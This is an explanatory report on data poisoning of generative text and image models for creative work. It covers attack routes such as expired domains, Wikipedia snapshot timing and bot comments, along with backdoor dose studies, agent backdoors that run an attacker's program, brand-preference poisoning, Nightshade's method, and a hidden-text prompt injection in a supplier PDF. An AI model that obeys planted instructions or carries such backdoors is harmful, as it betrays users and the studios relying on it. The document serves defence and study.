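# Data poisoning of generative AI and the security of AI pipelines for creative work

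## What is data poisoning, and where can bad data enter a creative AI system?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that an AI model learns from, or looks up while it works, to change its outputs. An attacker doesn't need direct access to the model. They can publish a web page, post a picture or contribute a file that other people's software then collects. The practice is older than generative AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Two years later, researchers attacked spam filters by feeding them "spam" full of words from ordinary letters, until the filters began to block legitimate mail.

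Generative systems, which produce text, pictures, sound or video, are more exposed than those early targets. Their developers gather training data from much of the public web, and a creative tool usually combines several models with plugins and documents from other sources.

### How text and image models learn

A language model learns by guessing the next word. Training software shows it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. This first, large-scale stage is called pretraining. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best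 use of its computing budget. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of human-written sample answers and comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers.

Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. They are trained on pictures with captions. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) describes a current open model that uses a version of this method called rectified flow. Let $x$ be a picture in compressed form, $\epsilon$ random noise and $c$ the caption. During training, the software picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1, forms the mixture $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, and adjusts the model $v$ to reduce the error $\|v(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x)\|^2$. This teaches the model the direction from picture to noise, given the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and steps in the opposite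 direction, with the user's prompt in place of $c$. Outsiders can influence two of these quantities, the picture and the caption, and someone who poisons an image model's training data manipulates one or both.

Many developers now have a model write the captions for their training images instead of using text scraped from the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) described training sets of 500 million to 5 billion scraped images, each paired with its ALT text, the description a web page displays if an image fails to load. For *Lens* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 captioned about 800 million images. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) used 137 million image-caption pairs. Its developers recaptioned the web images with Qwen3-VL because ALT text is often noisy, but they kept some original captions that matched their images well.

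Poisoned data can also enter a model after its initial training, each time developers update it with newly collected data. Shan and colleagues note that developers tend to update existing models this way because training a new one is expensive. They put the cost of the first Stable Diffusion model at about $600,000.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a second way for documents to shape an answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides RAG into six stages. Documents are stored in an outside source. Software cuts them into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a request arrives, a retriever selects the best-matching chunks, another step adds them to the prompt, the model writes its answer, and the system delivers it. RAG doesn't change the model's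 weights, so a document affects only the answers for which the retriever selects it.

### A small studio and the people who can write to it

A hypothetical small advertising studio writes copy with a text model rented from a hosting company and makes images with an open model fine-tuned on its archive of past campaigns. One such model, Mage-Flow, needs 18 to 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a well-equipped desktop computer is enough. A designer has downloaded a LoRA plugin, a small file of added weights that gives the image model a watercolour style. The copywriters' AI assistant searches the web and a store of brand documents, such as style guides and product sheets.

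| Where bad data can enter | Who can write there | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Web text behind the text model | Anyone whose pages the developer's crawler collects | The developer's next training run |
| Sample answers and ratings for fine-tuning | The developer's contractors, and sometimes users | The developer's next fine-tuning |
| Web pictures and ALT text behind the image model | Anyone who posts pictures | The developer's next training run |
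| Machine-written captions | Anyone who can corrupt the captioner, or alter pictures so that it misdescribes them | When the developer trains on the captions |
| The studio's archive | Staff, freelancers, clients, picture libraries | The studio's next fine-tuning |
| The LoRA plugin | Its maker, and whoever supplied the maker's pictures | When the designer loads it |
| The brand-document store | Staff, clients and suppliers with upload rights | Once the store indexes the document and a search finds it |
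| Web search | Anyone whose page ranks high enough | Once a search finds the page |

Someone who posted no pictures when a dataset was compiled can still poison it later. Publishers of large image sets often distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content at the old picture's address.

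A dirty-label poison is a training example with the wrong caption, such as a picture of a cat captioned "dog". If the developer discards that caption and a sound captioning model writes "a cat on a sofa", the example is no longer poisoned. Developers who keep web captions often check them too. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes filters that remove pairs whose picture and text do not match. These practices give attackers a reason to use clean-label poison, in which the caption is right but the attacker has subtly altered the image. Replacing captions also makes the captioning model worth attacking. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) cites work in which researchers poisoned captioning models to reach the image models downstream. Some of these components are used in several pipelines. Qwen3-VL, for example, wrote captions for the Nemotron model and also encodes the user's prompts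 in Mage-Flow, so a hidden defect in it could reach both.

The studio can inspect its own archive and documents, but it can hardly inspect the web data behind the models it starts from. A few bad files have the most influence in the studio's own data, which is much smaller. Twenty bad pictures make up 1% of a 2,000-picture archive, but only one in 40 million pictures in a dataset the size of the one behind Lens.

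### What counts as poisoning

Sources define data poisoning differently. Vassilev and colleagues limit it to the training stage, as does *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the security non-profit OWASP, also includes embedding data, which software converts into numerical vectors. The wider definition is more useful for creative work, because a false product sheet in the document store can spoil an advertisement as thoroughly as a false sentence in the training data.

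Prompt injection works differently from poisoning. An attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. In a third kind of attack, an adversarial example, the attacker alters an input to a finished model, for example by adding a faint perturbation to a logo so that an image checker misclassifies it. Only that input is affected, because the attack does not change the model's weights or the document store.

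Ordinary malware attacks the computer. OWASP gives the example of malicious pickling, which exploits the fact that some model files can run code when a program opens them. A single downloaded plugin could carry both malware and a poisoned style, and a virus scan would not detect the poisoned style.

An honest mistake can affect a model in the same way as deliberate poisoning. If an intern files 300 photographs of one client's bottles under another client's name, the image model learns the wrong bottle, just as it would if a saboteur had mislabelled them. The difference is intent, which doesn't affect training but matters for defence, because a saboteur studies the filter and tries again. The intent need not be criminal. Shan and colleagues offer artists a poisoning tool to deter companies from scraping their pictures despite an opt-out. An artist who uses it is poisoning data, whether or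 not doing so is justified.

A single false web page can be hard to classify under these definitions. For example, a competitor publishes a page falsely saying that a client's paint contains a banned solvent, and the studio's assistant finds it through web search and repeats the claim. Months later, a developer's crawler collects the same page, and the developer trains a new text model on it. Under the wider definition, both events are data poisoning. Under NIST's scheme, only the second is training-data poisoning. The nearest heading for the first is "knowledge base poisoning", which NIST lists under indirect prompt injection even when the planted text contains no command. The practical differences matter more than the labels. In retrieval, the model uses only a handful of documents, so one page can determine the answer, but the damage stops when the page disappears from the search results.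 In training, the page's influence depends on how much else has been written about the paint, which may be very little for an obscure product, and deleting the page afterwards does not remove what the model has learned.

In the second case, a supplier's PDF in the brand store contains a line of white type on a white background, instructing any AI system to recommend the supplier's products. This is prompt injection delivered through a contaminated store. It resembles poisoning because the line stays in stored data until a system retrieves it, but it works only if the model obeys retrieved text. A false claim in the PDF would still mislead a model that never does. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the first point at which the attacker acts, so they count several attacks of this type as knowledge poisoning. Both classifications are reasonable, and each points to a different defence. Treating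 the attack as poisoning suggests controlling who can upload, while treating it as prompt injection suggests separating instructions from data inside the system. Neither defence replaces the other, and Xu and colleagues note that detecting injected commands does not by itself prevent poisoning of the document collection.

This overlap also makes incident counts hard to interpret. OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The supplier's PDF could plausibly go under any of them. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on recorded incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this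 gap to security teams stopping most attempts before they reach a public database, which may well be true but is hard to check from the public record.

### What attackers want, and what they must control

The crudest poisoning attacks, which security researchers call availability attacks, try to damage a model's general performance. Against older classifiers, they required poisoning much of the training data; Shan and colleagues cite a figure of 20%. They are also easy to notice because the model's ordinary quality scores fall. Image models may be more fragile. When Shan and colleagues combined about 250 separate attacks, each on a different prompt, the image generator SDXL stopped producing meaningful pictures.

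Corrupting one concept takes fewer poisoned examples, because the attacker has to outweigh only the training examples for that concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned pictures, Shan and colleagues found that more than 92% of concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 pictures. "Dragon", a common subject in fantasy illustration, appeared in 0.049%. The attacker needs control over some training pictures and, for dirty-label poison, their captions, but does not need access to the training process.

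A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The trigger can be a patch in an image, a rare word or a writing style. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that performance on clean inputs holds up, so routine quality tests tend to miss the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the attacker must control both the training data and the later input that contains the trigger. In creative work, however, the attacker may not need to control the input, because copywriters will supply a trigger phrase like "summer sale" themselves. The attack can also require little data. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant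 a backdoor in a language model.

Of an attacker's possible aims, promoting a brand or a claim is the closest to the studio's own trade. The model keeps working, but its answers favour that brand or claim. An attacker can do this through training data, but it is often easier to use the document store or the web, which requires only a page or file that the retriever will select. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed list of known questions from attacks that try to steer every future question about some product, topic or claim. The broader kind is harder to defend against, and researchers have neglected defences against it. In their survey, 31 of the 64 papers on attacks pursue broad targets of this sort, some of them to extract private data, while only 2 of the 56 papers on defences address such targets. These figures count research papers and don't measure how often anyone tries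 such attacks outside a laboratory.

### Reading the experiments

Results depend heavily on what the experimenters let the attacker know. An attack is white-box if the attacker can use the target model's internal weights and black-box otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call anything between that and black-box "gray-box". The studio's rented text model is a black box to outsiders. Its image model is closer to a gray box, because anyone can download the original model but not the studio's fine-tuned copy. Black-box attackers often prepare poison on a surrogate, a similar model they control, and rely on the effect carrying over to the target. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats this as workable even for attackers who see nothing of the target's training.

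Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Shan and colleagues, for example, used an automatic image classifier and human judges to test whether a prompt for one thing produced a picture of another. For attacks on retrieval, the rate depends on which cases the researchers count. If the retriever selects a planted document for half of the relevant questions, and the document sways 90% of the answers to those questions, the rate is 90% when only those questions are counted and 45% when all relevant questions are.

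A filter's miss rate is the share of poisoned items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of good items it blocks. Suppose the studio screens 10,000 archive pictures, of which 50 are poisoned, and the filter blocks 45 of those along with 199 of the 9,950 good ones. The miss rate is 10% and the false-positive rate is 2%, but fewer than one in five of the blocked pictures are poisoned. The studio can check all 244 blocked pictures by hand. On a set of 800 million images, a filter with the same false-positive rate would discard about 16 million good ones, so a developer has a strong reason to loosen the filter and accept more misses.

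## Can an outsider poison the web text that a language model learns from?

An outsider who wants to change what a language model learns has to get enough text into its training data to affect the finished model. For years researchers studied the effects of poisoned data and assumed that an attacker could insert it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether someone with little money and no inside knowledge could place chosen material in the datasets that developers download.

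### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues' attack on image datasets is to buy lapsed domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. The buyer can change the picture that an address returns but not its caption, which is stored in the list. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 408 million pictures, would cost $60 a year or less. Older lists are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed. Expired domains accounted for 6.5% of the pictures in PubFig, a set of faces from 2010, but 0.7% of those in LAION-400M, from 2021. Even new lists can contain lapsed domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to gather, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

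The researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset to find out whether anyone still downloads from such lists. They logged the requests and returned only an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, kept the original captions and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of the targeted picture 60% of the time.

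The attack on text targets Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers and instead publishes full snapshots twice a month. Volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. But the copying software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can forecast when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues' forecasts were mostly right to within half an hour. In 18 months of edit history, about a third of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they checked, the median was 8.2% and the maximum 25.3%. They made no edits, and expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

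The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack. In one set of 3.3 million pictures, a single domain looked suspicious, and it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. After the researchers' warning, six datasets added a cryptographic hash of every picture, which changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes, because site owners often resize and re-encode their files. When the team downloaded the 3.3 million pictures again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day, by which time volunteers would have undone about 90% of the bad edits.

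### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small target. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training collection, and general web crawls supply nearly all the rest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how an attacker could reach those ordinary pages without owning any of them, by having a bot post comments. (Site owners have it easier, and the protest project Poison Fountain asks them to serve bad data to AI crawlers from their own pages.)

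The commenter doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect or which of them a developer will keep, so Graf and colleagues treat success as a product of probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

Here "injectable" means that the attacker can post on the page, "captured" means that the comment remains after software reduces the page to plain text, and "not filtered" means that this text passes the developer's filters. To estimate the values, the researchers searched for comment sections in 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In stored copies of pages with comment sections, they replaced the real comments with poison in the form of question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered copies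 through the extraction and filtering software behind Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 pages tried |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
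| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, so the chance of inclusion is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, the number that sufficed in the backdoor experiment by Anthropic and its British partners, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). A bot can skip the pages without comment sections, so it would post only about 6,300 comments.

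In some respects, this estimate makes the attack look easier than it would be. It counts any page with a comment section as injectable, but in the researchers' survey of comment software, only 23% of such pages accepted posts without an account. A bot confined to those would have to look through some 840,000 pages to place its 6,300 comments. More importantly, the researchers didn't post anything on a live site. They replaced comments that a site had already published, so the calculation leaves out spam filters and moderators. If those stopped nine comments in ten, the bot would need to post 63,000, which is more work but not an unrealistic number for automated software. The estimate also relies on one developer's filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

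Rewording the comments barely helps the attacker, because the filters score each page as a whole and a false comment under a sound article largely passes or fails with the article. Pages with their original comments survived the filters only slightly more often than the poisoned ones, at 7.2%. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier failures, survival did not significantly improve. Graf and colleagues propose stripping out comment sections before training, which would remove the poison without developers having to recognise it.

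Anyone can buy advertising space through an exchange, but this failed completely as a way to add text to other people's pages. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found that 93% were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when somebody opens the page. None of the slots contained a text advertisement. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, as some crawlers do. Most of the advertisements appeared, but 76% of the slots held them in separate frames, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. About 6% of the slots did put text on the page, but all of it was either Google's automatic topic links or stray program code. The test covered only advertisements that exchanges place automatically, not sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page themselves.

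Some developers also have a language model rewrite scraped text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to teach a model to write gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. A trigger for unsafe answers survived in 6.7%, although the unsafe content itself survived in 70%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes nearly all of the strangest-looking poison but leaves most of the promotional claims that a marketer would plant.

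### How many poisoned documents it takes

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of 72 language models trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of them were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. At that ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger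 appears in its prompt, and then produces gibberish.

They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random text a very high one. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents they saw no success. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share of poison fell more than twentyfold, and the attack worked equally well.

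This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by extra clean text. The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that were followed by a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. If this carries over to commercial models, larger training sets don't protect against such attacks and give attackers more places to post.

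The estimate of 190,000 pages combines this dose with Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, but the texts in the two studies differ greatly in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has perhaps 50. If the number of poisoned tokens matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to try more than six million pages. It isn't clear from either study whether documents or tokens are the right unit. The gibberish is also the type of poison that rewriting removes almost entirely.

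The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden calls to other software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered rather than their share of the data, since 750 was still the bottom of the range even when it made up 49% of the data. The clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor no longer stayed hidden and was easy to catch.

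### A hidden trigger and a general loss of quality

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, describe the damage as a function of the share of poison, which seems at first to contradict the finding that only the count matters. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing triggers followed by random characters or by French text. They then set the triggers aside and tested the models on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned tokens, their measure of damage is

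$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of a matching clean model}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ that fits the measurements is not a whole number, and it changes with model size and training time. This is odd because a simple argument predicts that $a$ should be 2. Suppose clean training brings a model to the lowest point of a smooth error curve. A small share of poison then moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The curve is flat at its lowest point, so the error rises only with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth problems of this kind generally give an exponent of 2, so a fractional exponent needs another explanation.

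Halder and colleagues propose that much of what a model has to learn lies in rare, extreme examples. A learner that trims extreme values keeps out some poison but loses some of this information, and the best compromise shifts as the share of poison changes. They work this out exactly for a simplified regression problem, in which damage grows as the share of poison raised to the power $a$, and a number $q$ sets how quickly extreme values become rare. With plenty of clean data for every feature, the poison is diluted and $a = 2 - 2/q$. With only a few clean examples per feature, one poisoned example can dominate, and $a = q/(q+2)$. For $q = 2$ the exponents are 1 and ½, so filtering out 90% of the poison would reduce the damage by 90% where data are plentiful but by only about 68% where they are scarce. Whether real language models behave like this regression problem depends on assumptions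 that the researchers leave for future work.

The findings of Halder and colleagues are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Halder and colleagues state that they did not measure whether an attack succeeds, and they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. Under their law, the general loss of quality shrinks towards zero as the share of poison falls, but a trigger can still work at a share of 0.00016%. A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything has to add poison in proportion to the size of its training set, while one who wants a single hidden response may not have to.

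### What survives later training

A behaviour planted in pretraining reaches users only if it survives the developer's fine-tuning, which mostly uses private and cleaner data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining attacks survive fine-tuning. But when they kept training the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell.

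Earlier experiments suggested that some poison survives later training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a gibberish trigger still worked after alignment training, the fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful and safe, when poison made up 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. It also describes poison that needed no trigger and made the finished models consistently favour a chosen product or factual claim over another. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive, noting that these models had at most 7 billion weights and that the larger ones were not trained on the usual amount of text for their size.

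Graf and colleagues repeated the preference test on five models, each trained on about 40 tokens per weight. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one company on cost, comfort, safety or some other ground. They drew the poison from 40 of these and kept the other 20 for testing. In the test, the model is given two versions of an answer that are identical except that the company names are swapped. The score is how often the model gives the higher probability to the version that favours the attacker's choice, so a model with no preference scores about 50%. The table shows how much the score differed from that of a clean model of the same size when poison made up 0.1% of tokens.

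| Weights in the model | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after instruction tuning (points) | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on sample requests and answers, removed most of the preference, especially in the larger models. Adding more poison did little to change this. In the largest model, a hundredth of the dose produced a shift of 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after tuning, and the final shift was almost the same as with the full dose. That smaller dose was still about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of average length. With only 20 test answers per pair of companies, a shift of two or three points may be little more than noise. When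 the researchers wrote the poison as plain text without question-and-answer labels, none of the preference remained in the largest model after tuning.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a different behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, using three stages of unpoisoned training: fine-tuning on sample answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which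 a user at that company would type without the attacker's help.

When the trigger was the file path, the smallest finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 13.1% of prompts, the middle-sized one for 51.9% and the largest for 92.7%. The largest issued it in 50.9% of single tries. With the rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5% over 32 tries. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The 92.7% result came from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, while sample dialogues showing the behaviour produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves intact what the model has learned as a fact.

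Larger models kept less of a brand preference but more of a malicious command. One plausible reason is that a preference affects everyday answers, so fine-tuning on everyday examples can weaken it, whereas clean data rarely contain anything that would activate a hidden trigger. Differences in the poison may also matter, since Hu and colleagues generated theirs from thousands of topics in 50 styles, while each brand preference came from 40 questions and answers. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

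The usual objection to the 250-document result is that the models were small and the behaviour trivial. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. The later work supports the objection on the number of documents needed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents failed in every run with both triggers. In the largest model, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000, each in a single run, so the difference is probably chance. The 92.7% result took around 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages to place that many, even if a comment could be as effective as a whole document.

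The part of the objection about trivial behaviour is weaker now that poison placed only in pretraining has produced a harmful action that lasts through three stages of clean training. It is still unclear whether the attack works on much larger models. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and the largest tested for the malicious command had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rose with model size in everything they tried, but this extrapolates across several orders of magnitude. Commercial developers also often add a phase of high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and its effect on poison is unknown.

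### Copywriting tools that favour a brand or a claim

For the advertising studio, a planted preference is a more realistic worry than gibberish or a hijacked command line. A text model that favours one paint maker still writes fluent copy, and the bias needs no trigger. A rival company has an obvious motive, and plain claims survive rewriting better than any other poison that Graf and colleagues tested. But instruction tuning almost eliminated these preferences in their larger models. Together with the more lasting bias in the 2024 experiments, the evidence suggests that poisoning could slightly bias some answers. It does not show that a comment campaign could make a current commercial model reliably recommend a product.

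These tests used famous companies, which the web already covers extensively. None used an obscure product, where a few hundred surviving comments might be most of the training text about it. Smaller languages may be similarly exposed because, as Graf and colleagues point out, an attacker can more easily saturate their limited web text. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

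A preference tied to a trigger might last longer. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective trigger was one that came from the user's own request, as "summer sale" would come from a copywriter's brief. The malicious command was a fixed string of text, like a slogan or a stock claim, so a model could conceivably learn to insert a slogan or claim whenever a brief mentions, say, exterior paint. This is an inference from experiments on software agents and would need to be tested on advertising copy.

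A studio can adapt the brand test by asking the tool to compare two products many times, swapping the names in half of the requests, and checking whether it keeps favoring the same name. A consistent lean would not prove that anyone had poisoned the model, since the web is full of sincere opinion and ordinary marketing. The clean models in Graf and colleagues' test already scored between 51% and 57% for the attacker's choice. The lean might also come from a false page that the tool found through web search, and an attacker can produce the same praise much more easily that way than by poisoning the model. Repeating the test with web search and the brand-document store switched off shows whether the lean comes from the model itself.

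## How do poisoned pictures change what an image model draws?

An image model learns what to draw for a word from pictures whose captions contain that word or something close to it. An attacker who wants the model to draw cats when asked for dogs therefore has to outweigh only the dog pictures in the training set. Even a very large set may hold few pictures of any one thing.

### How few pictures stand behind a word

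Shan and colleagues use the term "concept sparsity" to mean that few training pictures are linked to any one concept. For example, 0.0087% of the 600 million captions in LAION-Aesthetic contain the word "alien", which is about 52,000 pictures.

The other 599.9 million pictures matter little because training moves the model towards the prediction with the lowest squared error, which is an average over the pictures that share a caption. A photograph captioned "red bicycle" barely affects the average for aliens. If an attacker added 5,000 false "alien" pictures, they would make up 0.0008% of the dataset but nearly 9% of the pictures captioned with that word.

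A model also learns about aliens from pictures captioned "extraterrestrial" or "little green men", so Shan and colleagues made a second count by meaning instead of wording. More than 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the pictures, or fewer than 1.2 million.

### From mislabelled pictures to Nightshade

Shan and colleagues began with a crude dirty-label attack. To make a model draw cats when asked for dogs, they paired captions that mention dogs with pictures of cats. They needed between 500 and 1,000 such pairs to corrupt a concept. The mismatch is obvious to anyone who looks at a pair, and software that compares pictures with captions can also detect it. The attack is also inefficient because cat pictures differ in pose, background and style, so their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out.

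Nightshade, the improved attack, deals with both problems. The attacker first selects real dog pictures whose captions express the concept "dog" most clearly. An image generator then makes cat pictures from a plain prompt, which gives a consistent set of typical cats. Finally, software alters each dog picture $x$ so that the image model processes it almost as if it were one of the generated cats, $x_a$. The software searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

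$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<p$$

Here $F$ is the feature extractor, which in most current models compresses a picture into the numbers that the model trains on. $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the distance between two pictures in that compressed form, and $p$ limits the visible change. A person still sees a dog and the caption "dog" is still correct, so this is clean-label poison. But the model trains on the compressed version, which is now close to the compressed version of a cat picture.

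The researchers tried this on 121 concepts, mostly everyday objects and some art styles. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and further trained three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 new captioned pictures each (an appendix gives 50,000). The attack succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84% of the time with 200. An automatic classifier and human raters gave similar results. Some pictures still showed the right object but had faults, such as a dog with six legs. Raters considered only 40% of the pictures that showed the right object usable after 25 poisoned examples, and 20% after 50.

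These small numbers depend on the size of the update. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetic, only about nine captions would mention an alien, so 100 poisoned pictures would outnumber the new clean ones by more than ten to one. The model could already draw aliens before the update, but nearly all the new examples it trains on would be false. When Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion, at about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held for the whole of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 1,000 pictures for "alien" and 6,000 for "dragon", which is far more than 100 but still manageable for a determined group.

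In the text experiments described earlier, about 250 documents planted a backdoor regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. Image poisoning probably differs because training on clean pictures of dogs counteracts the poisoned ones, whereas clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger phrase and so doesn't weaken the backdoor.

### Related words and general collapse

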